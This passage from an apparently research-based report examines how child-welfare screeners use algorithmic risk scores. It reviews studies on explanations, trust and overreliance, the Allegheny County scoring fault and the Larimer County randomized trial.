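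One supervisor thought such a list could help them justify an override if the facts behind a high score had little relevance to the family. Others wanted to remove dead relatives and people no longer in the child's life from the calculation. Two call screeners worried that they might use this power in a biased way, and suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score.

Explanations using similar past cases were more popular than in Larimer, but they also drew the strongest objection. One supervisor, who saw no reason why another family's outcome should matter, said, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." Displaying similar cases makes this objection more obvious, but it applies to the whole tool, including the score, because the percentage attached to a score also summarizes what happened to other families.

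Workers were also unsure how to use a curve showing the range of plausible scores for a child. Some expected it to help in borderline cases, while others said they would ignore it or find it confusing. They preferred a warning that a case was unusual, especially if the warning listed missing information. One supervisor criticized this too, because the report already showed that nobody had named a perpetrator.

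### Explanations and wrong predictions

Nobody tested Sibyl or the Allegheny sketches against real outcomes, so the evidence on decisions comes from other tasks. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is unusually relevant because it reports experiments on linear models with their weights on display. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices, some alone and the rest with a model's help. The researchers randomly varied whether people could see the model's weights and whether it used two facts or eight, but kept its predictions the same.

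People who could see the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. However, on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with hidden weights, even though they said they were slightly more confident in its predictions (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale). The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people.

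The last apartment was a test of whether people would correct a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it far too highly because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected the error less than people who saw only the prediction, even though the weights showed its cause. The repeat experiment gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers kept people from noticing that the apartment was strange. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its errors better than similar groups had earlier. In the fourth, some people also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. A single line about a missing file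 may help a screening team more than ten accurate bars. The third experiment also somewhat supports Douglas County's practice of discussing the allegation before opening the score, even if that practice makes teams slower to change their minds.

An explanation can also raise accuracy just by making people defer to a model that is more accurate than they are. To rule this out, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission questions. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short written argument.

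On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the answer gave 88%, no improvement. The pattern was the same on the other tasks, and explanations written by a person didn't help either.

When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions, because they were more likely to accept the error. On book reviews, it made them about 5% more accurate. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on books and learned to be wary of it.

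Both studies are several years old, and language models can now write far more fluent explanations, which may make the problem worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI's answers more when they came with explanations, but much of the increase was on questions the AI got wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change. The comparison between right and wrong answers was exploratory and needs confirming, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues found.

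Other recent results are more varied. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants looked at the explanations and valued them, but the explanations did not significantly change their confidence in their decisions or how often they accepted the AI's advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who had first chosen wrongly were more likely to switch to the AI's correct suggestion if it came with text or a bar chart than if it came with highlighting or no explanation. The benefit was mainly for people with no experience of AI, who switched 76.7% of the time with text and 72.6% with bar charts, compared with 51.1% and 53.0% for experienced users. Even with text, which worked best for them, experienced users followed the AI into an error 36.9% of the time.

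In an older experiment, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), participants judged the fat content of food with advice from an AI. Adding explanations to the advice raised the share of correct answers from 68% to 74% and also raised trust. The size of the gain in accuracy is uncertain because only 19 people received the advice without explanations.

Explanations can still help in some settings. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of doctors in intensive care, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) report that earlier research found mixed effects on reliance and performance, inconsistent across studies. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task. A county therefore can't assume that an explanation that worked for beer reviews, or for another agency, will work for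 its screeners.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People may welcome an explanation even when it adds no information. "This score is high because the model predicted a high risk of removal" is worded like a reason but only repeats the score. Researchers call such explanations placebic, after the placebo.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested explanations on 189 Americans who were learning when a person should start claiming Social Security to receive the most money. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One third also read a useful explanation of the answer, one third read one with no useful information, and the rest got none. All the participants then worked through ten new cases without help.

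People who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, but they rated the explanations no more satisfying. People who had read empty explanations did no better at the task than those who had read none. People who had read useful explanations clearly earned more bonus money for accuracy than those who had read none, but the difference in the size of their errors fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The study is stronger evidence that people can't tell good explanations from bad ones than that good explanations teach a great deal.

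Questionnaires on trust have the same weakness. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier study of a food recommendation system, by Eiband and others, in which real and empty explanations raised reported trust equally. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), rules, pictures and plain language all raised trust scores. Explanations can affect behaviour in the same way. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) reports that the presence of an explanation, not necessarily its quality, moved people's answers further towards the AI's. People were still most accurate when both the predictions and the explanations were good. A screener who trusts a score more when bars appear beside it may be responding to their content or merely to their presence, and a trust survey wouldn't distinguish the two.

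### When checking is cheap

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the problem, many people won't check it.

They tested this with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. For some, the screen also highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would find the mistake. They measured overreliance by how often people accepted a wrong exit.

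In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because following the path was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because tracing them was almost as tedious as starting from scratch. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people were in that group. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one.

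Vasconcelos and colleagues give the best account of why so many explanations fail, but they tested it on mazes, where errors are easy to see because a wrong path always crosses a wall. The contributions shown for a risk score add up to the score even when it is wrong. A screener can find an error only by comparing the explanation with other information, usually the family's files, while other reports wait.

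### What a caseworker can check

The list of contributions can still tell her where to look.

| Question | Can a screener answer it before deciding? |
|---|---|
| Does this record belong to this person? | Usually, by comparing names and dates of birth |
| Do four past referrals describe four separate incidents? | Yes, if she can open the reports |
| Is the relative behind a large bar dead or out of the child's life? | Often, from the file or by calling the reporter back |
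| Did the tool leave someone out? | Partly, since the caller may not know who lives there |
| Is the weight on past referrals right? | No, this takes outcomes from many families |
| Is 16% the right probability for this child? | No, and the child's own outcome won't settle it |

Suppose the sibling's foster placement in the invented example actually belongs to another child with the same name. Removing it lowers the log-odds by 1.2 and the probability from 16% to about 5%. Correcting a one-year error in the child's age changes the probability by less than one percentage point. A screener with two minutes to spare should check the placement rather than the age, and she could not have known this from the score alone.

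A wrong record is different from a correct one that seems unfair. An Allegheny supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues about fathers who had gone to jail ten years earlier and had since become productive citizens. Deleting the jail record would treat such a father as someone who had never been to jail, and the model's data provide no evidence that the two carry the same risk. The model's estimate already averages over fathers who changed and fathers who didn't. The supervisor may well know which kind a particular father is, which is a good reason to give the score less weight, but nobody can say how many points to take off.

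The same caution applies to relatives. Allegheny's rules require staff to include some people who no longer matter to the child, such as dead relatives. If the developers trained the model on households recorded that way, a score calculated without a dead grandfather may look more sensible but be less well calibrated, because nobody has tested the model on households with such people removed.

Missing information is the hardest to check, because an absent record has no bar in the chart. One Allegheny call screener remembered a child with serious behavioural problems whose treatment records were in another county. The score was low, and staff had to screen the report in anyway. Even a perfect list of contributions would not have included the treatment, and a list of the ten largest would have left out most of the smaller clues that something was missing. A list of matched records would at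 least show which people the tool had failed to match, and a county could reduce it to one line above the bars: "No records matched for one adult in this household: date of birth missing." A screener could check that line in about a minute, often with one phone call.

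## Whether stated confidence follows a tool's error rate

A warning that a file is missing helps a screener judge that report. Over months of use, she also needs to know roughly how often files go missing, and her confidence in the tool should fall if it starts to happen more often. Agencies usually learn about confidence by asking staff, but the answers can't replace watching their decisions. One Allegheny screener said the score never changed her recommendation, and then she changed it. The answers can still be useful if stated confidence falls when the tool makes more errors and rises when it makes fewer.

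### Lawyers and imaginary tools

Between September 2024 and February 2025, researchers surveyed 76 legal professionals who work in US child welfare. They read descriptions of hypothetical AI tools with different error rates and said how willing they would be to rely on each. Respondents trusted the more accurate tools more, and this increase was largest among women and more experienced attorneys. Most wanted a high standard of accuracy, and most thought AI more suitable for decisions about safety and well-being than for ending parental rights.

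The direction of the result is reassuring, but the survey is a weak guide to caseworkers. The respondents were lawyers, only 16% knew of an AI tool being used in one of their cases, and fewer than 10% had used one for their own decisions. The comparisons between groups also depend on very few people. The most important limitation is that the descriptions stated the error rate, while a RED team isn't shown one and has to form its own impression of how often the tool is wrong.

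### Stated and observed accuracy

Experiments can separate the accuracy people are told about from the accuracy they see. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports experiments in which Americans recruited online predicted whether people at speed dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, the researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 cases, participants saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. They then judged 20 more cases.

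At the end, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model in each half. People who had heard a higher figure reported more trust, but the figure explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings for the first half and less than 1% for the second. The 5% is a little uncertain because people rated the first half from memory, after seeing the model's results.

Two further experiments varied what people saw. In the first, with 757 new participants, being told that a model was 60% or 90% accurate no longer made a significant difference to reported trust after people saw it get only 55% of cases right. In the second, another 1,042 people saw a model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. Their reported trust followed those results whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

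People's stated trust responds to a model's performance when someone tallies the results for them. They also seem to compare the model's accuracy with their own. In the first experiment, people followed the model more often after seeing the results screen, including those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had done at least as well as the model, and Yin and colleagues suspect that this comparison raised participants' trust. Comparing accuracy is a sensible basis for trust, but caseworkers rarely know their own accuracy or the tool's.

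The wording of the question also matters. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed dating task with 1,224 people and showed the model's confidence beside each prediction. Participants estimated the chance that the prediction was right after every case, and rated their overall trust at the end. The table gives the effects in the second half of the experiment as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

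| What differed between groups | Belief that a prediction was right | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy: 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.10 (could be zero) |
| Observed accuracy: 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Displayed confidence: high or low | 0.56 | No effect found |

Displayed confidence had the largest effect on belief and none on overall trust. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest anchoring as one explanation, since people saw a number between 0 and 1 and then had to give one themselves. If a county displays "35%" and later asks staff how likely removal is, they may repeat that figure.

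The changes in belief were also far too small. In the groups whose model would later score 55%, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% raised participants' average estimate by only 2.7 percentage points before they saw any results. In Lee and See's terms, their trust moved in the right direction but had poor resolution.

Very large differences in accuracy are easier to notice. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment with classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The more accurate the classifier, the further people moved towards its answers. Among people given the most accurate classifier, average self-reported trust was 2.7 whether or not its explanations were faithful. A risk score that slowly gets worse is probably less obvious than a classifier that is nearly always wrong.

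### What else makes people confident

People who aren't told how accurate an adviser is can still notice how often the adviser agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who received no feedback reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often, but not in advisers who were more accurate. Agreement still affected trust when participants received feedback.

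Agreement can be good evidence. If a person and a tool answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, then

chance of agreement = wa + (1 − w)(1 − a)

where w is the person's accuracy and a is the tool's. Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate tool in 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate tool in 56%, a difference she might notice. But in the first half of Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, people's own answers were right only 54% of the time. At that level they would agree with the better tool in 53% of cases and the worse one in 51%, so agreement would tell them almost nothing.

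People probably give a model's agreement more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, chose 20 speed dating cases on which most people gave the same answer with high confidence, though that answer was sometimes wrong. They built models that matched the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of those cases. Participants who knew nothing about the model's performance relied on it more in later cases if it had agreed with them more often. In a second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy, and the level of agreement no longer affected how much they relied on it.

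This may be why Eiermann and colleagues never saw a RED team question a score that matched its view. The teams decided first, so they could check every score against their own judgment, and nobody gave them the accuracy figures that might have mattered more to them than agreement. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on a model that shares their biases and too little on one that would correct them. If a team and a score both give too much weight to a family's poverty, their agreement will reassure the team without making either more reliable.

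A smooth presentation can have a similar effect. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 2005 experiment in which Koriat and Bjork found strong overconfidence when material felt fluent. The paper argues that students reward features that make learning feel easy, even when they learn less. A trainer whose demonstration runs smoothly may get better ratings than one who stops to show the group a missing file.

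Staff may also adopt a colleague's opinion of a tool. The closest evidence is an experiment by Kennedy and others, described by Yin and colleagues, in which people chose between hypothetical models for predicting reoffending. They paid most attention to the algorithm's source, the size of its training data and its stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the data were relevant. A supervisor's recommendation is some evidence if she has checked scores against files, but six team members repeating it add no further evidence.

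A serious miss can also lower confidence in a tool, whatever its error rate. Yin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed human predictions, and others in which failures affected trust more than successes. According to Rechkemmer and Yin, an equal number of correct decisions does not fully restore the lost trust. A screening team will and should remember a child who scored 3 and was badly hurt, but they can't tell from that case whether such injuries follow one in 50 low scores or one in 5,000.

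Even reporting a tool's errors may lower people's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, found that people who gave a system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. This happened when the task had objectively correct answers but not when the feedback was a matter of opinion. A county that asks screeners to report unmatched files and fixes the matching may therefore see their confidence fall while the tool improves.

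### How little twenty cases show

A screener who simply counts the tool's errors first has to decide what an error is. A score calculated without the stepfather's file is clearly an error, and she can verify it by checking the household against the matched records. But she shouldn't count a score of 20 as an error just because the child stays at home, since children with that score usually do.

If 10% of the tool's scores have such a fault and she checks 20 cases chosen at random, the chance that she finds none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20% have a fault, the chance is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Finding none is therefore stronger evidence against a 20% fault rate than against a 10% rate.

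| Errors found in 20 cases | Chance if 10% of scores are faulty | Chance if 20% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1% |
| 1 | 27% | 6% |
| 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 19% | 21% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% |

If a screener found no errors, she would have fairly good evidence that she was using the better tool, but three errors would be almost equally likely with either. If she decided to accept the tool after two errors or fewer, she would reject the better tool about a third of the time and accept the worse one about a fifth of the time. She would need to check about 150 cases to tell them apart with 95% reliability. A screener who relies on memory does worse, because she is more likely to remember the scores that surprised her.

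Participants in Yin and colleagues' experiments also put a lot of weight on 20 cases. The models' stated accuracy came from a test on 500 people. A model that was right for 450 of those and then for 16 of the next 20 has a combined accuracy of 466 out of 520, or 89.6%, so someone who had been told 90% should hardly change her estimate. She should give more weight to recent cases if the tool is now used on different people or with worse data, which is a real possibility for a county tool. But participants were told only that the first test used "a large data set", so they could not have calculated how much weight to give each set of results.

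People may not learn to judge a tool's accuracy even if they see more cases and learn the outcomes quickly. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that defendants would be arrested or miss court before trial, and 732 to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 people. Most participants had a risk assessment to help them, and one group learned the outcome after every prediction. None of the groups could consistently judge the quality of their own predictions or the tool's. The participants were laypeople, but their task resembled a caseworker's in that the tool gave a probability, which a single outcome can't prove right or wrong.

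### Judging one's own work with AI

A worker may misjudge both the tool and her own performance with it. Recent evidence comes mainly from chatbots and other assistants built on language models. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with law school admission questions in which AI help raised scores by about three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves most when working without AI, but that pattern weakened or disappeared when people used it.

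People can also mistake a tool's contribution for their own skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an earlier study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it and did not notice the decline. Screeners may be less prone to this mistake, because a risk score does much less of their work than a chatbot does of a student's. But a screener who has learned to guess the score accurately could still believe that she has become better at judging risk.

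Even simple reports of how often people use a tool can be wrong. In an experiment reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted they would use AI on 33% of tasks, but people used it on 47%. On easy tasks the figures were 20% and 38%. The researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. An agency that asks staff how often they use a score, as Allegheny's evaluators did, should compare the answers with the software's records.

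Confidence in one's own answer affects how open a person is to advice. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% when they were most confident. Relying less on the AI when confident is sensible only if confident answers are more often right. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) argue that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

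### Telling staff how often the tool is wrong

Publishing a tool's error rate may reassure people whatever the rate is. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to detect deception with a model's help. A statement of the model's accuracy raised their trust even when the claimed accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. Trust fell only slightly as the claim dropped from 87% to 50%. A later experiment on deceptive text, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust, so the effect may not be reliable. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, before participants saw the results screen, they followed a model described as 60% or 70% accurate about as often as one with no stated accuracy, and followed it noticeably more often only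 when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%.

A confidence figure for each prediction gives people more information, but they have to invent their own rules for using it. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) quotes participants who saw such figures. One became "very skeptical" below 50%, another investigated below 45%, and a third ignored the figure and followed the AI whenever they had no idea of the answer. A county could reduce this inconsistency by explaining what staff should do at each confidence level.

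Showing people the tool's accuracy beside their own may help more. In *Adapting to the algorithm* (2022), Liang, Sloane and colleagues told participants an algorithm's accuracy and gave them training and summary feedback on their own performance. Across three experiments, the direct comparison encouraged people to use the algorithm selectively. A county could make this comparison for record checks, where staff can learn the right answer quickly. It would have to wait two years to do so for removals, and it would have no fair comparison for the families it never investigated.

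Frequencies might be clearer than percentages. Yin and colleagues used only one wording and thought that other ways of expressing accuracy needed study. For a risk score, a count is useful because it has to specify the error. "The tool is 94% accurate" could mean many things, but a screener who reads "In 6 of every 100 reports we checked, the tool missed at least one adult's records" knows what to look for. A county would still have to test whether its staff adjusted their confidence any better.

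An uncertainty range would show why the county's figure deserves more weight than a worker's impression. By the usual 95% standard, a screener who finds no faults in 20 cases can't rule out a fault rate of up to about 14%, while a county that finds 60 faults in 1,000 randomly chosen reports can put the rate between about 4.5% and 7.5%. Yin and colleagues and Rechkemmer and Yin recommend helping people understand this kind of uncertainty, but neither team tested a way to do it. A range around the tool's overall fault rate is simpler than a range around each child's score, which Allegheny's workers disagreed about, and it needs updating only when the county repeats the check. The range should include the date of the check, because last year's fault rate wouldn't reflect a data field that broke last month.

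## Whether decisions follow the tool's reliability

After Allegheny County launched its tool in August 2016, a software fault sometimes entered zero in several data fields where the true value was not zero, so call screeners saw scores that left out part of a family's record. This was the same problem as the stepfather's missing file, on a larger scale. No agency could ethically give staff wrong scores about real children as an experiment, so the accident is a rare chance to check whether decisions depend on the score's reliability.

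### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared the results with the scores screeners had seen up to December 2017. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice about them. That left 11,802 reports.

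Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, though De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report what share were wrong. At worst, the displayed score for foster placement was more than 12 points too low. Some reports also carried the wrong label. At the time, a report with a placement score of 18 or more was labeled a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

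| Reports | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports labelled "mandatory screen-in" | 66% |
| Reports that had this label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

The difference for the mistaken label is modest. Staff still investigated 57% of those cases, but they would have investigated some of them without any label, since the county screened in about 45% of all reports.

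Staff handled scores that were too low much better than scores that were too high. When a score was too high, they showed no clear pattern except in the top band, where they screened in fewer of these reports. This may be because a screener who finds four earlier reports in the files can see that a score of 11 is too low, but would find nothing specific there to show that a score is too high.

The investigations suggest that these departures were good decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators did not see the scores, so the scores could not have swayed them directly.

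### Catching an error or ignoring the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners could often tell when a score was too low, but their percentages could have been the same if no screener had looked at the score.

Suppose screeners ignore the score and decide only from the allegation and the files. They investigate 60% of families with long histories and 30% of the rest. A fault then erases the history from some calculations, so a few families with long histories get a score of 13, the same as many families without them. Among families that score 13, the screeners still investigate 60% of those with long histories and 30% of the others, so they appear to correct the tool's mistakes without knowing that it made any.

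Allegheny's screeners did not ignore the tool completely. Before the launch, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they screened in 71%, while the overall rate hardly changed. Yet among reports that qualified for the label, they screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw. If the displayed score had caused the rise, the share should have stayed closer to 58% for reports shown with a low score. There may have been too few of these reports to reveal a difference, or the tool's arrival may have led screeners to search the records more carefully regardless of the score.

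Some recalculated scores also differed from the displayed scores only because staff had since learned more about the family, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. An investigation is a good way to learn such things. If it found another adult with a record, the recalculated score could rise, and the screener would then appear to have recognized that the displayed score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault, but the changes could still exaggerate the pattern.

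The evidence suggests that screeners relied more on their own knowledge of the case than on an understanding of the tool. They could still open the correct records in the county's data system, and they had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. The tool showed them a score but none of its inputs, so they could not see that a count of earlier reports was wrongly zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs might have exposed the error, or might have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to open the files. The researchers also ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

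In the county's early 2017 surveys, most screeners reported seeing scores that seemed inaccurate, and only half were confident in the tool's accuracy. Part of this doubt was probably justified, because the fault had made some scores wrong in that period. But a screener who thinks a score is too low for a family whose files she has just read may be relying on her detailed knowledge of the family, without knowing anything about the model.

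### The Larimer County trial

The fault in Allegheny shows what staff did when some scores were wrong. A trial in Larimer County compared outcomes for children when staff had a working score and when they had none.

Grimon and Mills ran the trial from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups and was meant to keep it there if somebody reported the family again. Teams could open the score for households in only one group, and otherwise handled both groups the same way. Using the score was voluntary, and managers did not monitor whether teams used it. Teams wrote the score down in 73% of the discussions where they could open it, so they consulted it at least that often.

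To measure harm without relying on the county's own decisions, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They report in the February 2026 version of their paper that access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injury by 21%. An earlier version gave 29%, and the estimates in this table correspond to that figure.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score |
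|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions with an injury, per child | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Children in the worst 1% of a combined index of harm | 1.6% | −1.1 percentage points |
| Investigated children on whom investigators found an injury | 6.0% | +5.1 percentage points |
| Reports that teams screened in | About 30% | No clear change |

The index of harm combines urgent hospital visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, intentional injuries and recorded maltreatment. The estimates are uncertain. The fall of 0.06 injury admissions has a standard error of 0.024, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 6% to about 51%. Both published figures are well within that range.

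### Better choices at the same score

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not do it by following the score, since they investigated no more families than before and did not investigate children with high scores more often.

In an invented example, 100 children score 16. When the teams can't see the score, they investigate 30 of these children, five of whom are in serious danger. When they can see it, they investigate a partly different 30, eight of whom are in serious danger. A supervisor who checked only the share of children investigated at each score would see no change, although seeing the score had affected several decisions.

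Random assignment gave both groups of families about the same mix of risk. If the children screened out with the score's help later came to less harm than those screened out without it, the teams using the score must have been better at recognising who was safe. Their index of harm was 0.074 standard deviations lower, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

The trial also offers some evidence on how good teams' judgment was when they disagreed with the tool. When teams could not see the score, the children with a score of 20 whom they screened out went on to have an average harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. When teams could see it, they screened out just as many children with a 20, but those children came to much less harm, close to the average for the control group. This would fit with teams looking twice at a high score and overriding it for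 good reasons, but the difference in harm again falls short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.071).

The teams' notes provide some evidence of how their discussions changed. With the score available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from about 59% to 63%, and the share with words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from about 65% to 69%. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated reports, including those whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the work of summarising a family's history, which let them focus more on what was new in the current allegation, information the model could not use. The changes in wording are small, and notes are an imperfect record of what people think, but this explanation fits the rest of the results.

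These teams had good conditions for using a score well. Trainers had worked through cases where staff should not follow the score. Workers knew which information the model had, and they could look up nearly all of it themselves. The county's local partners had agreed on the inputs, and the developers had designed the tool around needs that workers had described. But every team had the same preparation, so the trial cannot show whether any of it mattered. Teams still discussed only the 1-to-20 score, not the percentage beside it. The benefits also did not grow over the 17 months, though they might have if staff had been learning to use the tool better.

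Grimon and Mills also acknowledge that the scores may have helped just because seeing any score reminds a team to think about the family's history. If so, random numbers would have provided part of the benefit. They consider this less likely because teams' discussions and decisions varied with the size of the score.

### How firm the Larimer result is

Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre developed the tool, ran the trial's randomisation and supplied the scores, and the trial is part of a research programme she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers. Their main outcome comes from hospital records that the developers did not have, which makes it much harder for anyone with a stake in the tool to influence the result.

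The changes to the analysis plan are a more serious reason for caution. Grimon and Mills registered a list of hospital outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them into an index. Their main index shows a fall in harm of 0.061 standard deviations. If the index records only whether each kind of visit happened, and not how often, the fall is 0.056 and no longer statistically significant.

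They also decided later to use only the 3,431 of 4,681 children who entered the trial in its first year. They reasoned, sensibly, that later entrants had little time to show any benefit before the trial ended and teams could see everyone's score. With all the children included, the fall is 0.049 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold.

A coding error also overwrote some of the random assignments, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children whose group they could not establish. The attempt to fix the error moved 80 others from the control group to the group with scores. Grimon and Mills disclose these problems and test whether they change the results. The estimates still indicate less harm, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

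### Why Douglas County looks different

The Douglas County trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman has no comparable result for children's health. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates, but lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children's later outcomes.

The lack of evidence that the tool helped in Douglas County does not show that it failed to help, partly because of how the trial assigned the score. In Larimer, a family was supposed to stay in the same group throughout. In Douglas County, the researchers randomised teams by day, so a family could meet a team with the score in March and a team without it in June. If each group was equally likely, half of all families with two reports would have ended up in both groups, and an injury in August could not be attributed to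 either one. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.

The order of the meeting is another plausible reason. Larimer's teams saw the score before they deliberated. Douglas County's teams saw it after they had decided, and the meeting transcripts show that it rarely changed their minds. Showing the score before the discussion gives it a better chance of affecting which questions people ask.

But the two counties may differ less than they seem to. In Larimer, a higher score did not lead to more investigations either. With only meeting transcripts and investigation rates, Grimon and Mills could easily have concluded that teams looked at the score and carried on as before. The improvement appeared only in hospital records. Douglas County's teams may have improved in a similar way without anyone being able to measure it, although the transcripts contain little of the discussion that would have produced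 such an improvement.

Differences in training explain less, since Douglas County's trainers also told staff what the score left out. The content of the models might matter more. Most of the Larimer model's predictive power came from a family's history with child protection, which teams were already looking up, while public benefits were the largest group of inputs to Douglas County's model. Teams may find it easier to connect a high score with the case when they have already seen its main inputs.

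Larimer's teams were also larger, with about five people, compared with a minimum of three in Douglas County. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. But nobody randomly assigned team size, training, model or meeting order, and the two counties differ in all four, so it is impossible to tell which matters.

### A score that appeared only in the morning

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares how decisions changed in morning and afternoon screening sessions in another western county, where a technical limit meant the software could display scores only in the morning sessions. The comparison uses about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each for one person on one report.

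With the score available, teams screened in fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the screened-in families to a less intrusive form of assessment. Both effects were small and faded over time, and neither appeared for higher-risk reports.

Staff who understood the score well could produce this pattern. In the Colorado counties, removal is very rare after a low score but far from certain after a high one. A team that knew this might close a doubtful case because of a low score and treat a high score only as a reason to read the files. But overworked staff would also welcome any reason to close reports, so the pattern does not prove that they understood the probabilities.

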